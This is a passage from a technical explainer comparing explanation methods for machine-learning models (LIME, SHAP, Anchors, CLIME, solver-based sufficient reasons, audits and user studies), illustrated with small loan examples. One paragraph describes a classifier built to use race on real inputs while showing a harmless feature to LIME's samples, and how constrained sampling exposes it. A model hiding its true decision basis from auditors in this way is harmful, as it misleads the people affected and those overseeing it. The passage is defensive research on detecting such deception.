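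Drawing a whole row also differs from drawing each feature separately, as LIME does. Sundararajan and Najmi use the product of two features that are always equal to show that the difference matters. If half of a bank's applicants had both a job and a pension and the rest had neither, a bank that required both would approve half of its real applicants, but only a quarter of the cases made by drawing the two features separately. For an approved applicant, marginal SHAP would then divide 0.5 between the features if it drew whole rows, and 0.75 if it drew the features separately. An analyst who reports "marginal" attributions should therefore also say whether the values of the absent features came from one row or from several.

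According to Alibi's documentation, the program keeps the features in a rule within the same category or range and samples the others from a training set. This could mean sampling from all rows or only from those that satisfy the rule. Alibi returns examples of the sampled cases with each explanation, so users can check this with the loan data. If the anchor for (1,1,1) is "permanent job, no missed payments" and some of the examples have no pension, the draws aren't fully conditional.

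For text, Alibi's language-model setting comes close to conditional sampling. It uses a model such as BERT, which predicts hidden words from the words around them. In the sentence "This is a good book", it can hide "book" and suggest words that fit after "good", so the replacements depend on the words the rule keeps. But they follow the patterns the language model has learned, which may differ from those in the reviews or e-mails the classifier receives.

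Alibi can fill several gaps in a sentence in two ways. In the parallel setting, the language model processes the sentence once and Alibi draws each hidden word separately, so a new word may fit the kept words but clash with another new word. The autoregressive setting fills one gap at a time and takes earlier replacements into account, but it needs a pass through the language model for every hidden word. To save time in the parallel setting, Alibi can reuse a partly hidden sentence for several samples. With a setting of 0.1, it produces 100 samples from 10 such sentences, which makes the samples less varied.

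### Treating dependent features as one

Some of the disagreement disappears if the analyst doesn't separate features that always occur together. Aas and colleagues suggest grouping strongly dependent features and reporting one total per group. They divided the 28 mortgage features into 12 groups, computed an attribution for each feature, and added these up within each group.

An analyst can instead treat each group as a single player from the start. In the loan example, the job and the pension then enter or leave a coalition together. Fixing that pair gives v = 0.5, fixing the record also gives 0.5, and fixing everything gives 1. The pair and the record therefore get 0.375 each, with either value function and at either bank. The sampler also creates only applicants who could exist.

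Adding up the attributions afterwards doesn't quite achieve this, since the conditional total for the job and the pension is 0.333 and the marginal total is 0.375. The totals agree exactly only if the groups are independent of one another, which real groups seldom are. With grouping, a customer also can't tell from the 0.375 whether the bank checks the job or the pension, which she would want to know if she could get a pension without a permanent job.

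## Checking explanations against the whole model

An anchor with τ = 0.95 can have exceptions in up to 5% of the cases it covers. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values in the input guarantee the prediction without exception, whatever values the other features take. Researchers who work with formal logic also call it an abductive explanation. They usually look for a minimal one, which is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed.

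The first bank approves everyone with a permanent job and a clean record, and any rule that omits either condition also covers someone the bank refuses. These two conditions, {x1, x2}, are therefore the only minimal sufficient reason for its approval of (1,1,1). The third bank's approval has two minimal sufficient reasons, a permanent job with a clean record and a permanent job with a pension.

If D gives every possible input some chance of appearing, a set of exact values is a sufficient reason exactly when its precision is 1. Otherwise, a set can have a precision of 1 without being a sufficient reason. At the first bank, "no missed payments and an employer pension" had a conditional precision of 1 when pensions and permanent jobs always went together, but (0,1,1) is refused under the bank's formula, so those two values aren't a sufficient reason.

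### Proving or refuting a rule with a solver

A single exception found by querying the model refutes the claim that a rule is sufficient for a prediction. Queries can rarely prove the claim, because that requires querying the model on every possible combination of values for the features the rule doesn't fix. A rule that fixes 5 of 30 yes/no features leaves about 34 million combinations.

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and it can check a rule without going through the inputs one by one. The analyst writes the model as a formula and has the solver look for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the rule is proved. Otherwise, it returns one as a counterexample. For the rule "permanent job" at the first bank, the solver would check whether x1 = 1 and x1 · x2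 = 0 can both be true, and return x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) checks explanations of boosted trees against the whole model by writing the model as if-then statements and equations. A boosted tree model adds up the scores of many small trees for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then statement: if the input meets the conditions along the path, the tree contributes the number at the end of that path. The equations add up these contributions and compare the totals.

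In one small example, a model sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one question per tree. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model calls it an amphibian. The reptile score depends only on whether the animal is venomous, and the amphibian score only on whether it has a tail. The viper is venomous and has a tail, so it scores 0.029 for reptile and −0.055 for amphibian. The toad is not venomous and has no tail, so it scores −0.045 for reptile and 0.008 for amphibian. The rule mentions neither feature, but it does mention hair and teeth, which none of the seven trees uses.

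A solver can also repair such a rule. Ignatiev and colleagues start from the full description of the animal and remove one condition at a time. After each removal, the solver checks whether the remaining conditions still guarantee the prediction. If they don't, they put the condition back. They try the conditions outside the faulty rule first, to preserve as much of the rule as possible. For the viper, this leaves "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail". The procedure needs at most one solver call per feature, but its result can depend on the order. At the third bank, it keeps the job and either the record or the pension, whichever it tries to remove later.

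These proofs require access to the trees, so the method isn't model-agnostic. Someone who can only query a lender's model can't use it, and each new type of model needs its own translation into logic. The computation can also be slow. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that fast algorithms for finding a minimal sufficient reason exist for several families of classifiers, but that the problem is hard for others.

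### Exceptions to LIME's and Anchors' explanations

Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees per class, and checked an explanation of every distinct input. A solver can check an anchor directly because it is a rule. To get a checkable rule from LIME's list of weights, they computed a minimal sufficient reason for each input, told LIME to select the same number of features, and treated its selection as a claim that those features' values guarantee the prediction.

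They call an explanation optimistic if at least one input, anywhere in the space of possible inputs, satisfies it but gets a different prediction.

| Dataset | Inputs | Anchors: optimistic | LIME: optimistic | Average conditions in an anchor | Average after repair or trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
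| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Some of the other explanations were valid but contained an unnecessary condition. These made up 20.6% of LIME's explanations on COMPAS, but at most 1.7% of the anchors on any dataset.

LIME had fewer optimistic explanations than Anchors on four of the five datasets, but the comparison favours LIME. It was given the number of features a sufficient reason needs, while Anchors stopped adding conditions as soon as a rule seemed precise enough. A rule with fewer conditions has more room for exceptions, and on the German credit data the average anchor had 2.2 conditions before repair and 9.0 after. LIME also does not present the features it selects as sufficient, so its percentages show what happens if a reader assumes that they are.

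A rule counts as optimistic if it has even one exception, so these percentages don't show how common exceptions are. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured this in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019). They calculated each anchor's precision over all possible inputs that satisfy it, counting every input once.

The models were binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1, so the whole network can be written as a logical formula. The networks were small, with about 25 neurons per layer, but the formulas still had 80,000 to 290,000 clauses. Exact counting was too slow, so a program estimated the counts instead. At the settings used, it guarantees only that each estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% probability, though the reported errors in practice are far smaller, around 4%.

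They explained 300 inputs from each of three datasets with τ = 0.95. Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99.

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs that satisfy the rule | Average gap, inputs close to the one explained |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The reported precisions were close to 1, so gaps this large must mostly be cases where the reported precision was too high. On the Adult dataset, the counted precision averaged about 0.65. The last column includes only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule.

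### Why an exception doesn't refute an anchor

Neither test shows that Anchors failed to meet its guarantee. A guarantee of 95% precision allows exceptions, so finding one doesn't refute it. The guarantee also applies to inputs drawn from D, whereas the counting study weighted every combination of values equally.

The first bank's anchor "permanent job" has a precision of 0.97 in the population where 97% of applicants have clean records. A solver immediately finds an exception, an applicant with a permanent job and missed payments. Counting all combinations equally gives a precision of 0.5. The gap of 0.47 is larger than the average gap on any dataset in the study, even though 0.97 is the correct precision for this population.

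Some of the counted combinations can't occur. Narodytska and colleagues describe any combination of values in their income example as plausible, but the features include being a husband and being married, so the count can include unmarried husbands. Their method accepts a formula defining the valid inputs, but in the experiments they used it only to restrict the count to nearby inputs, which reduced the gap on all three datasets.

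The gaps therefore reflect both errors in Anchors' estimates and the difference between D and an equal weighting of all inputs. Average precision on held-out data was at least 93.4% in the original Anchors paper, which suggests that the difference in weighting matters more. The solver's exceptions are still useful, because some are real cases, like the toad, and others could become real if the population changes. A developer looking for unexpected behaviour may care about them more than a customer would.

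### Can an irrelevant feature get the most credit?

Huang and Marques-Silva have used sufficient reasons to criticise SHAP as well. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. For the refused applicant (1,0,1), the missed payments alone guarantee refusal, so her job is irrelevant, yet SHAP gives it a value of 0.125.

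*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples of this and of worse mismatches. An irrelevant feature can get a larger attribution than a relevant one, and a relevant feature can get zero while an irrelevant one gets credit. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no models with arbitrarily many features. These results concern exact Shapley values, so better sampling wouldn't fix the mismatches. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva, 2023) concludes that these mismatches challenge the use of Shapley values in high-stakes applications.

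The smallest example in the 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues has two yes/no features, with all four inputs equally likely. The input to explain is (1,1).

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whenever x1 is 1 the output is 1, so x1 alone is a sufficient reason and x2 is irrelevant. The payoffs are v(∅) = 0.75, v({x1}) = 1, v({x2}) = 1.25 and v({x1, x2}) = 1. Fixing x1 first raises the average by 0.25, but fixing it after x2 lowers the average by 0.25. These cancel, so x1 has a Shapley value of 0. Fixing x2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so x2 has a Shapley value of 0.25.

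These attributions are correct as shares of the gap between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.75. The model uses x2 when x1 is 0, and SHAP's average includes those cases. But the attributions would badly mislead a reader who wants to know how the output for (1,1) could change. Changing x2 alone has no effect, while changing x1 alone raises the output to 1.5.

The problem also occurs outside tables of a few discrete values. Létoffé and colleagues built a similar example with a continuous model, which has no sudden jumps. In that example, the attributions are 0 for the relevant feature and 0.5 for the irrelevant one.

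### A value function based on sufficiency

The critics have since attributed the mismatches entirely to the value function, not the Shapley formula (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024, *Towards trustable SHAP scores*). They propose several alternative value functions. The one they developed further sets v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit when fixing it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one (*The Explanation Game*, 2025). The same calculation measures voting power, where a voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

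| Prediction | Usual SHAP attributions | With the sufficiency-based v |
|---|---|---|
| First bank approves (1,1,1) | 0.375, 0.375, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First bank refuses (1,0,1) | 0.125, −0.375, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third bank approves (1,1,1) | 0.458, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 |
| Two-feature example, (1,1) | 0, 0.25 | 1, 0 |

Under the new definition, a feature gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also don't depend on the numbers used to label the classes. In another of the paper's examples, the usual SHAP attributions are based on averages of the class labels 0, 1, 4 and 7, so renumbering the classes would change them.

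A simpler change would be to apply ordinary SHAP to whether the prediction stays the same. In the two-feature example, this gives x1 an attribution of 0.5 and x2 an attribution of 0. But the refused applicant's job would still get a nonzero attribution despite being irrelevant, so this isn't a general solution.

The sufficiency-based scores always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they don't show how far the prediction is from the average. They are also as strict as the solver's test, so a set of features that guarantees the prediction in all but one of a billion cases has v(S) = 0, the same as a set that has no effect.

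To compute the new scores, the program must test every coalition it draws for sufficiency. This is too slow for complex models, so nuSHAP can check a sample of inputs instead. It counts a coalition S as sufficient if no sampled input that shares the values in S gets a different prediction. This makes nuSHAP usable on black-box models, but the scores no longer describe the whole model. With many features, hardly any sampled inputs share all the values in a large S, so S may pass only because the sample contains no counterexample.

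In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the same samples for both tools. They scored agreement from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top three features. The average score was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, but below 0.1 on one of the larger tabular datasets and 0.00 for a convolutional network on MNIST. They conclude that the two tools' results have essentially no correlation, which is consistent with the MNIST result but not the iris result. Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is better, because the tools measure different things and nuSHAP's tests of sufficiency are weakest when there are many features.

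### Allowing a few exceptions

A probabilistic sufficient reason has to keep the prediction the same with at least a set probability, rather than in every case as a sufficient reason does. An anchor that fixes features to exact values has to meet the same condition, but the Anchors method checks it using an estimate of the precision instead of the true precision.

Computing that precision exactly is harder than checking an ordinary sufficient reason. A single exception refutes an ordinary sufficient reason, but the solver has to count the exceptions to a probabilistic one, which can mean dealing with exponentially many inputs. Finding the smallest probabilistic sufficient reason also requires searching over sets of features. The same combination of counting and searching made Koriche and colleagues' problem of minimising relevance error so hard.

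Removing conditions one at a time also stops being reliable. An ordinary sufficient reason stays sufficient when it gains a condition, so if no single condition can be removed, no smaller subset of its conditions is sufficient. Precision, however, can fall when a rule gains a condition. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have both a permanent job and a clean record, and also those who have neither. 2% of applicants have a permanent job and, independently, 2% have a clean record. For an applicant with both, the rule that fixes both features has precision 1. Removing either condition lowers it to 0.02, so the procedure keeps both, even though the empty rule has precision 0.961 and meets the threshold τ = 0.95.

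Sampling avoids the count, but it introduces a margin of error and a chance of failure. The remaining difficulty is sampling only inputs that make sense.

### Sampling under constraints

*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, by Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, presents CLIME, a tool that lets the user describe the permitted inputs with a logical formula. CLIME draws samples that satisfy the formula, with every permitted input equally likely or nearly so, and then fits a weighted linear formula as LIME does. It runs its solver on the user's description of the inputs, not on the model, so it still only needs to query the model.

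One test used a bank's records of telephone marketing. The constraints included that the time since the last contact is undefined if and only if the client has never been contacted, and that students are unmarried and under 35. Without the constraints, the explanation of one prediction listed the length of the call, a housing loan and three features about earlier contacts. Adding the constraints left only one of the three contact features in the explanation.

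CLIME also estimates fidelity, defined here as the share of permitted inputs for which the surrogate and the model predict the same class. If the true fidelity is well above a threshold γ, the estimate is within a chosen percentage of it with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true fidelity is well below γ, the program stops early and reports failure. With γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 5% and δ = 0.05, this first check against the threshold takes about 2,100 samples, regardless of the number of features. On 150 formulas from the earlier counting study, the method was on average 7.5 times as fast as counting.

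A low fidelity estimate can prompt the user to explain a narrower group of records. In the marketing data, average fidelity was 0.90 without constraints and 0.89 with the constraints on valid records, but it rose to 0.98 when the user also limited the explanation to clients who had never been contacted. In a model of incomes, explanations for men without a college degree had a fidelity of 0.68. Limiting the group further to those with no recorded capital gains or losses raised fidelity to 0.98.

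Fidelity may be high only because the user chose a region where the model is easy to approximate. At the first bank, a surrogate that always outputs 0 has perfect fidelity for applicants with missed payments, but it can't be used to learn how the bank treats anyone else. The constraints also only separate possible inputs from impossible ones, so rare and common applicants still get equal weight. Shrotri and colleagues regard weighted sampling as a straightforward extension.

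Constraining LIME's samples can help expose a model built to deceive. Earlier researchers had built a classifier that uses a sensitive feature, such as race, when an input looks real, but a harmless feature when the input looks like one of LIME's samples. On criminal reoffending data, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in all 200 explanations. Shrotri and colleagues restricted the samples to inputs that differed in at most two features from the three real cases nearest to the one being explained. The classifier couldn't distinguish these from real inputs, and race ranked first in 60% of the explanations. When they allowed five or more differences, the harmless feature almost always ranked first again. For a classifier not built to deceive, the top features hardly changed with the number of differences allowed, so such a change is a warning sign.

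### What an outside auditor can verify

CLIME's user can query the model at will, but rejected applicants or a consumer group may be able to collect only the decisions and explanations a company has already issued. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study how many such cases an auditor needs to tell whether the explanations match the model.

One way to audit a company's explanations is to treat each one as a region around the input, together with a simple classifier that should imitate the model there. For an anchor, the region is the set of cases that satisfy the rule, and the classifier gives the same prediction for all of them. The auditor receives randomly chosen cases, each with the model's decision and the company's explanation. The auditor aims to estimate how often the company gives a bad explanation, meaning one whose classifier disagrees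 with the model on more than a tolerated share of the region.

An auditor can test an explanation only with cases that fall inside its region, so smaller regions require more cases overall. If λ is the probability that a case lands in the smallest region, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that one procedure succeeds with about that many cases, up to factors that depend on the required accuracy. They also prove that with far fewer cases, any auditor will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations, even if the explanations are simple rules like anchors.

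An anchor that fixes ten independent, evenly split yes/no features covers about one case in 1,000. An auditor would have to collect around 60,000 random cases to find 59 that satisfy the rule, but someone who could query the model directly could create 59 such cases and test the rule immediately.

Linear explanations can have far smaller regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data spread over three concentric spheres. The model gives one label to the middle sphere and the opposite label to the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that bound is less than one billionth of the data.

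The lower bound describes the worst case, and its constants are loose. When λ is one in a billion and the tolerances are 0.01, the explicit bound in the proof rules out a successful audit only with up to about 73,500 cases. Many real anchors are also much easier to audit. The average lending anchor in the solver study had only 1.3 conditions, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that anchors can be auditable for tables with few features. They expect images to be much harder because the region covered by an image's explanation contains hardly any other natural photographs.

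SHAP falls outside Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework because its attributions don't define a region or a classifier to test. An auditor who knew the average prediction could check that the attributions add up correctly, but a dishonest company could easily invent numbers with the right total. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations can't guarantee that a complex model's explanations are genuine, and that such a guarantee would require an independent auditor with more access to the model.

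## Using an explanation to predict new cases

Suppose a reader uses an explanation of the first bank's approval of (1,1,1) to predict the bank's decisions on other applicants. With the anchor "permanent job, no missed payments", she can correctly predict approval for a quarter of them, but she has no prediction for the rest. LIME's surrogate covers every applicant. With equally weighted samples, it outputs 0.75 for applicants who meet both conditions and at most 0.25 for all others. If she predicts approval whenever the output exceeds 0.5, she is right about every applicant.

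SHAP's attributions are harder to use for predicting new cases. If a user starts from the average of 0.25 and adds 0.375 for a permanent job and 0.375 for a clean record, an applicant with only one of the two gets 0.625. The user would then wrongly predict approval for these applicants, who make up half of the total. The error comes from treating an absent feature as a "no", when SHAP gives it a random value.

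LIME does less well at the second bank. This bank approves applicants with both a clean record and a pension only if they have a permanent job, and everyone else only if they don't. LIME's surrogate is 0.75 − 0.5·x1, which predicts six of the eight decisions correctly but gets (1,1,1) wrong, the applicant whose decision it is meant to explain. Her anchor predicts her decision correctly, but it fixes all three features, so it covers only an eighth of applicants.

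### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues measured this trade-off in their 2018 paper, first with simulated users. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each of three datasets, which covered incomes, re-arrests after release from prison, and Lending Club loans. They explained each model's predictions on one part of the data, then used each explanation to predict the model's outputs on another part.

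A simulated user with an anchor predicts only when the rule applies. A LIME explanation doesn't specify which cases it covers, so Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two kinds of LIME user. The naive user applies the linear formula to every case. The other user predicts only when the formula gives a probability above some threshold. They tuned this threshold for each model until the user's precision matched that of the anchors, so that they could compare the coverage of the two methods.

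| Data and model | Anchors: precision | Anchors: coverage | Naive LIME: precision | LIME with tuned threshold: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic | 95.6% | 10.7% | 81.0% | 21.6% |
| Income, trees | 96.2% | 9.7% | 81.0% | 20.2% |
| Income, network | 95.6% | 7.6% | 79.6% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, logistic | 95.8% | 6.8% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, trees | 94.8% | 4.8% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
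| Re-arrest, network | 93.4% | 1.1% | 65.7% | 1.5% |
| Lending, logistic | 99.7% | 28.6% | 80.2% | 12.2% |
| Lending, trees | 99.3% | 28.4% | 79.9% | 9.1% |
| Lending, network | 96.7% | 16.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |

Anchors came close to their 95% target on real cases, missing it in two of the nine settings. But the average anchor gave no prediction for at least 71% of cases, and for 99% with the re-arrest network.

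The naive LIME user was right far less often, but made predictions for all cases rather than a selected few. The datasets were balanced between the two outcomes, so guessing would probably have been right about half the time. A single LIME explanation therefore contained some information about distant cases, but not enough to rely on.

With the tuned threshold, LIME had greater coverage in five settings and anchors in four, including all three lending models. A real user could not match this version of LIME, because its threshold was tuned using the test answers. The thresholds also ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models trained on the same data. A cut-off based on distance from the explained case, which is closer to what "local" suggests, did worse.

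A reader can compensate for low coverage by looking at several anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues chose sets of explanations greedily to cover as many cases as possible. Ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the cases, more than LIME explanations did at the same precision.

### The study with 26 students

The human participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student used anchors for one of two datasets, income or re-arrest, and LIME for the other. For each dataset, they first looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, and then two. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases. They also predicted another model's answers to 20 questions about photographs, before and after seeing explanations.

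The students were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table, coverage is the share of cases the students predicted, and precision is the share of those predictions that were right.

| Task | Explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| Income | one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
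| Income | one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Income | two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| Income | two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest | none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| Re-arrest | one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| Re-arrest | one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest | two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Re-arrest | two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |
| First photograph | none | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 |
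| First photograph | LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| First photograph | anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
| Second photograph | none | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| Second photograph | LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| Second photograph | anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

Students had clearly higher precision with Anchors than with LIME in four of the six comparisons, and they were faster with Anchors in all six. They had higher precision and coverage with LIME in the other two, which were the re-arrest data after one explanation and the income data after two. For the first photograph, LIME made students willing to answer many more questions but lowered their precision below what they had achieved with no explanation.

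Multiplying precision by coverage gives the approximate share of all cases that students predicted correctly. This share was higher with LIME than with anchors in every comparison. After one explanation on the income data, students with LIME predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and about 28% incorrectly, while students with an anchor predicted about 43% correctly and none incorrectly. They had already predicted about 44% correctly before seeing any explanation, so the anchor prevented wrong predictions without increasing the number of correct ones. Whether that is better depends on how bad a wrong prediction is compared with no prediction.

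The drop from 100.0% to 87.4% after a second anchor is odd, because a second rule doesn't make the first less reliable. Perhaps students started answering cases that neither rule covered, since their coverage rose by 19 points. The sample was also small. If half of the students used anchors on the income data, the 100.0% comes from about 56 predictions by 13 people.

### Requiring an answer every time

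The 2018 study's design suits anchors, because students could answer "I don't know" without losing precision. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made participants answer every question and chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. If the model were usually right, participants could predict its output quite well by working out the true answer and ignoring the explanation.

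In one study, 32 undergraduates predicted a model's output on movie reviews and an income dataset, with explanations from LIME, Anchors and three other methods. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

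This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Income data | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Anchors | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |

Average accuracy before any explanation was 71% on the income data and 63% on the reviews. Of the ten combinations of method and data, only LIME on the income data showed a statistically significant gain (p = 0.014). If no method had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value that low about 13% of the time. The results also don't establish that LIME was better than Anchors, because the margins of error are larger than the difference between the two methods. Most combinations had only three or four participants.

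When Hase and Bansal split the results by type of test instead of data, Anchors improved accuracy by 0.9 points in the forward test and 5.7 points in the counterfactual test. LIME improved it by 5.7 points in the forward test and 5.3 points in the counterfactual test. None of these four changes was significant.

One example shows why an anchor may not help with an altered input. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The prediction became negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. The anchor no longer applied to the altered sentence, so it gave no indication of this change. LIME didn't help either, because it gave five words weights below 0.04 in magnitude, against a baseline of 0.91, which suggested that changing a few words would make no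 difference. After participants had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 answers about this sentence were right.

The two studies are compatible, because Anchors help more when people may decline to answer than when they must also answer about cases outside the rule. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that LIME and Anchors might have done better in the forward test if the explained examples had been chosen to cover many kinds of input, as in the 2018 simulation.

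### Satisfaction with an explanation

People's opinions of an explanation are easier to collect than their predictions, but may not measure how well the explanation helps them predict. In the 2018 study, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME, but were more precise with anchors.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. On the income data, LIME averaged 5.4 and Anchors 5.0. A composite explanation that combined four methods averaged 5.1 but raised participants' accuracy by 0.3 points. The study found no evidence that participants predicted the model's output more accurately when they gave higher ratings. On the income data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and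 +5.3 points, so a modest relationship remains possible.

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate satisfaction with SHAP, LIME and Anchors on two medical datasets. The language model produced all the ratings while playing the parts of engineers, domain experts and lay users. SHAP had the highest averages, 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5, while LIME and Anchors scored between 3.7 and 3.9. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone predict a model's output. Corrales and colleagues plan to check the results with human participants.

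Using a language model to make the predictions wouldn't necessarily solve this. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations, in which case a correct prediction is not evidence that the explanation helped. The Financial Conduct Authority's 2025 experiment on credit decisions did measure people's performance, but at spotting errors in decisions rather than predicting new ones.

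### Why an attribution may not reveal the effect of a change

Neither the 2018 study nor Hase and Bansal's tested SHAP. Its limits in this role are the subject of a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They consider someone who knows the attributions for an input and wants to infer how the output would respond if a feature changed. The theorem has three premises:

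- The attributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the prediction minus a reference output such as the average. For SHAP this is local accuracy.
- The method is linear. In particular, if a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. A model can change far from the input while behaving as before near it, which is easy for neural networks.

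A rule can use the attributions to guess whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. For any such rule, the lowest success rate among models whose output rises and the lowest success rate among models whose output falls add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

For example, suppose two lenders score applicants only by income, and incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000. Both lenders give a score of 0.2 to everyone outside the range from 45,000 to 55,000. Inside that range, the first lender's score rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.8, while the second's falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.6. An applicant who earns 50,000 gets 0.7 from both. The average score at each lender is 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.25, so her income has an attribution of 0.45 at both. If she earned 2,000 more, her score would rise by 0.04 at the first lender and fall by 0.04 at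 the second. Someone who sees only the 0.45 would have to predict the same change for both lenders, and would be wrong about at least one.

The sign of the attribution doesn't help predict scores near the applicant either. If both lenders gave everyone outside the range a score of 1 instead of 0.2, the average would be 0.97 and the attribution −0.27, but the scores near the applicant would not change.

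The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models and doesn't establish how often such cases occur. SHAP can still do better than a coin toss. For example, if the reader knows that a lender's score is linear in income and also knows the average income, she can calculate the exact effect of a raise from the attribution, unless the applicant's income is exactly average.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets, using practical tasks such as recourse (finding a change that would give an applicant a better outcome) and identifying features on which a model wrongly relies. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that uses the model's gradients, often did no better than random guessing. This suggests that these methods can fail outside specially built examples too, although other tasks and models could give different results.

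### LIME and Anchors are outside the theorem

The proof covers SHAP with a marginal value function. The longer preprint, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), leaves the conditional version to future work. LIME doesn't meet the proof's premises because its weights aren't complete. At the first bank they add up to 1, but complete weights would add up to 0.75, the gap between the applicant's output and the average. Anchors doesn't meet the premises either, because it doesn't produce attributions.

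Even so, neither method necessarily shows the effect of a change. Suppose a fourth bank gives each applicant a numerical score, shown here next to the first bank's output.

| x1: permanent job | x2: no missed payments | x3: employer pension | First bank | Fourth bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
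| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the features are again independent and evenly split, the average output is 0.25 at both the first and fourth banks. The applicant (1,1,1) gets SHAP attributions of 0.375, 0.375 and 0 at both. LIME with equally weighted samples also produces the same surrogate for both, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Yet losing her permanent job would lower her output from 1 to 0 at the first bank and raise it from 1 to 2 at the fourth. Her pension has a SHAP attribution and a LIME weight of 0 at both banks, but losing it would raise her output at the fourth by 2.

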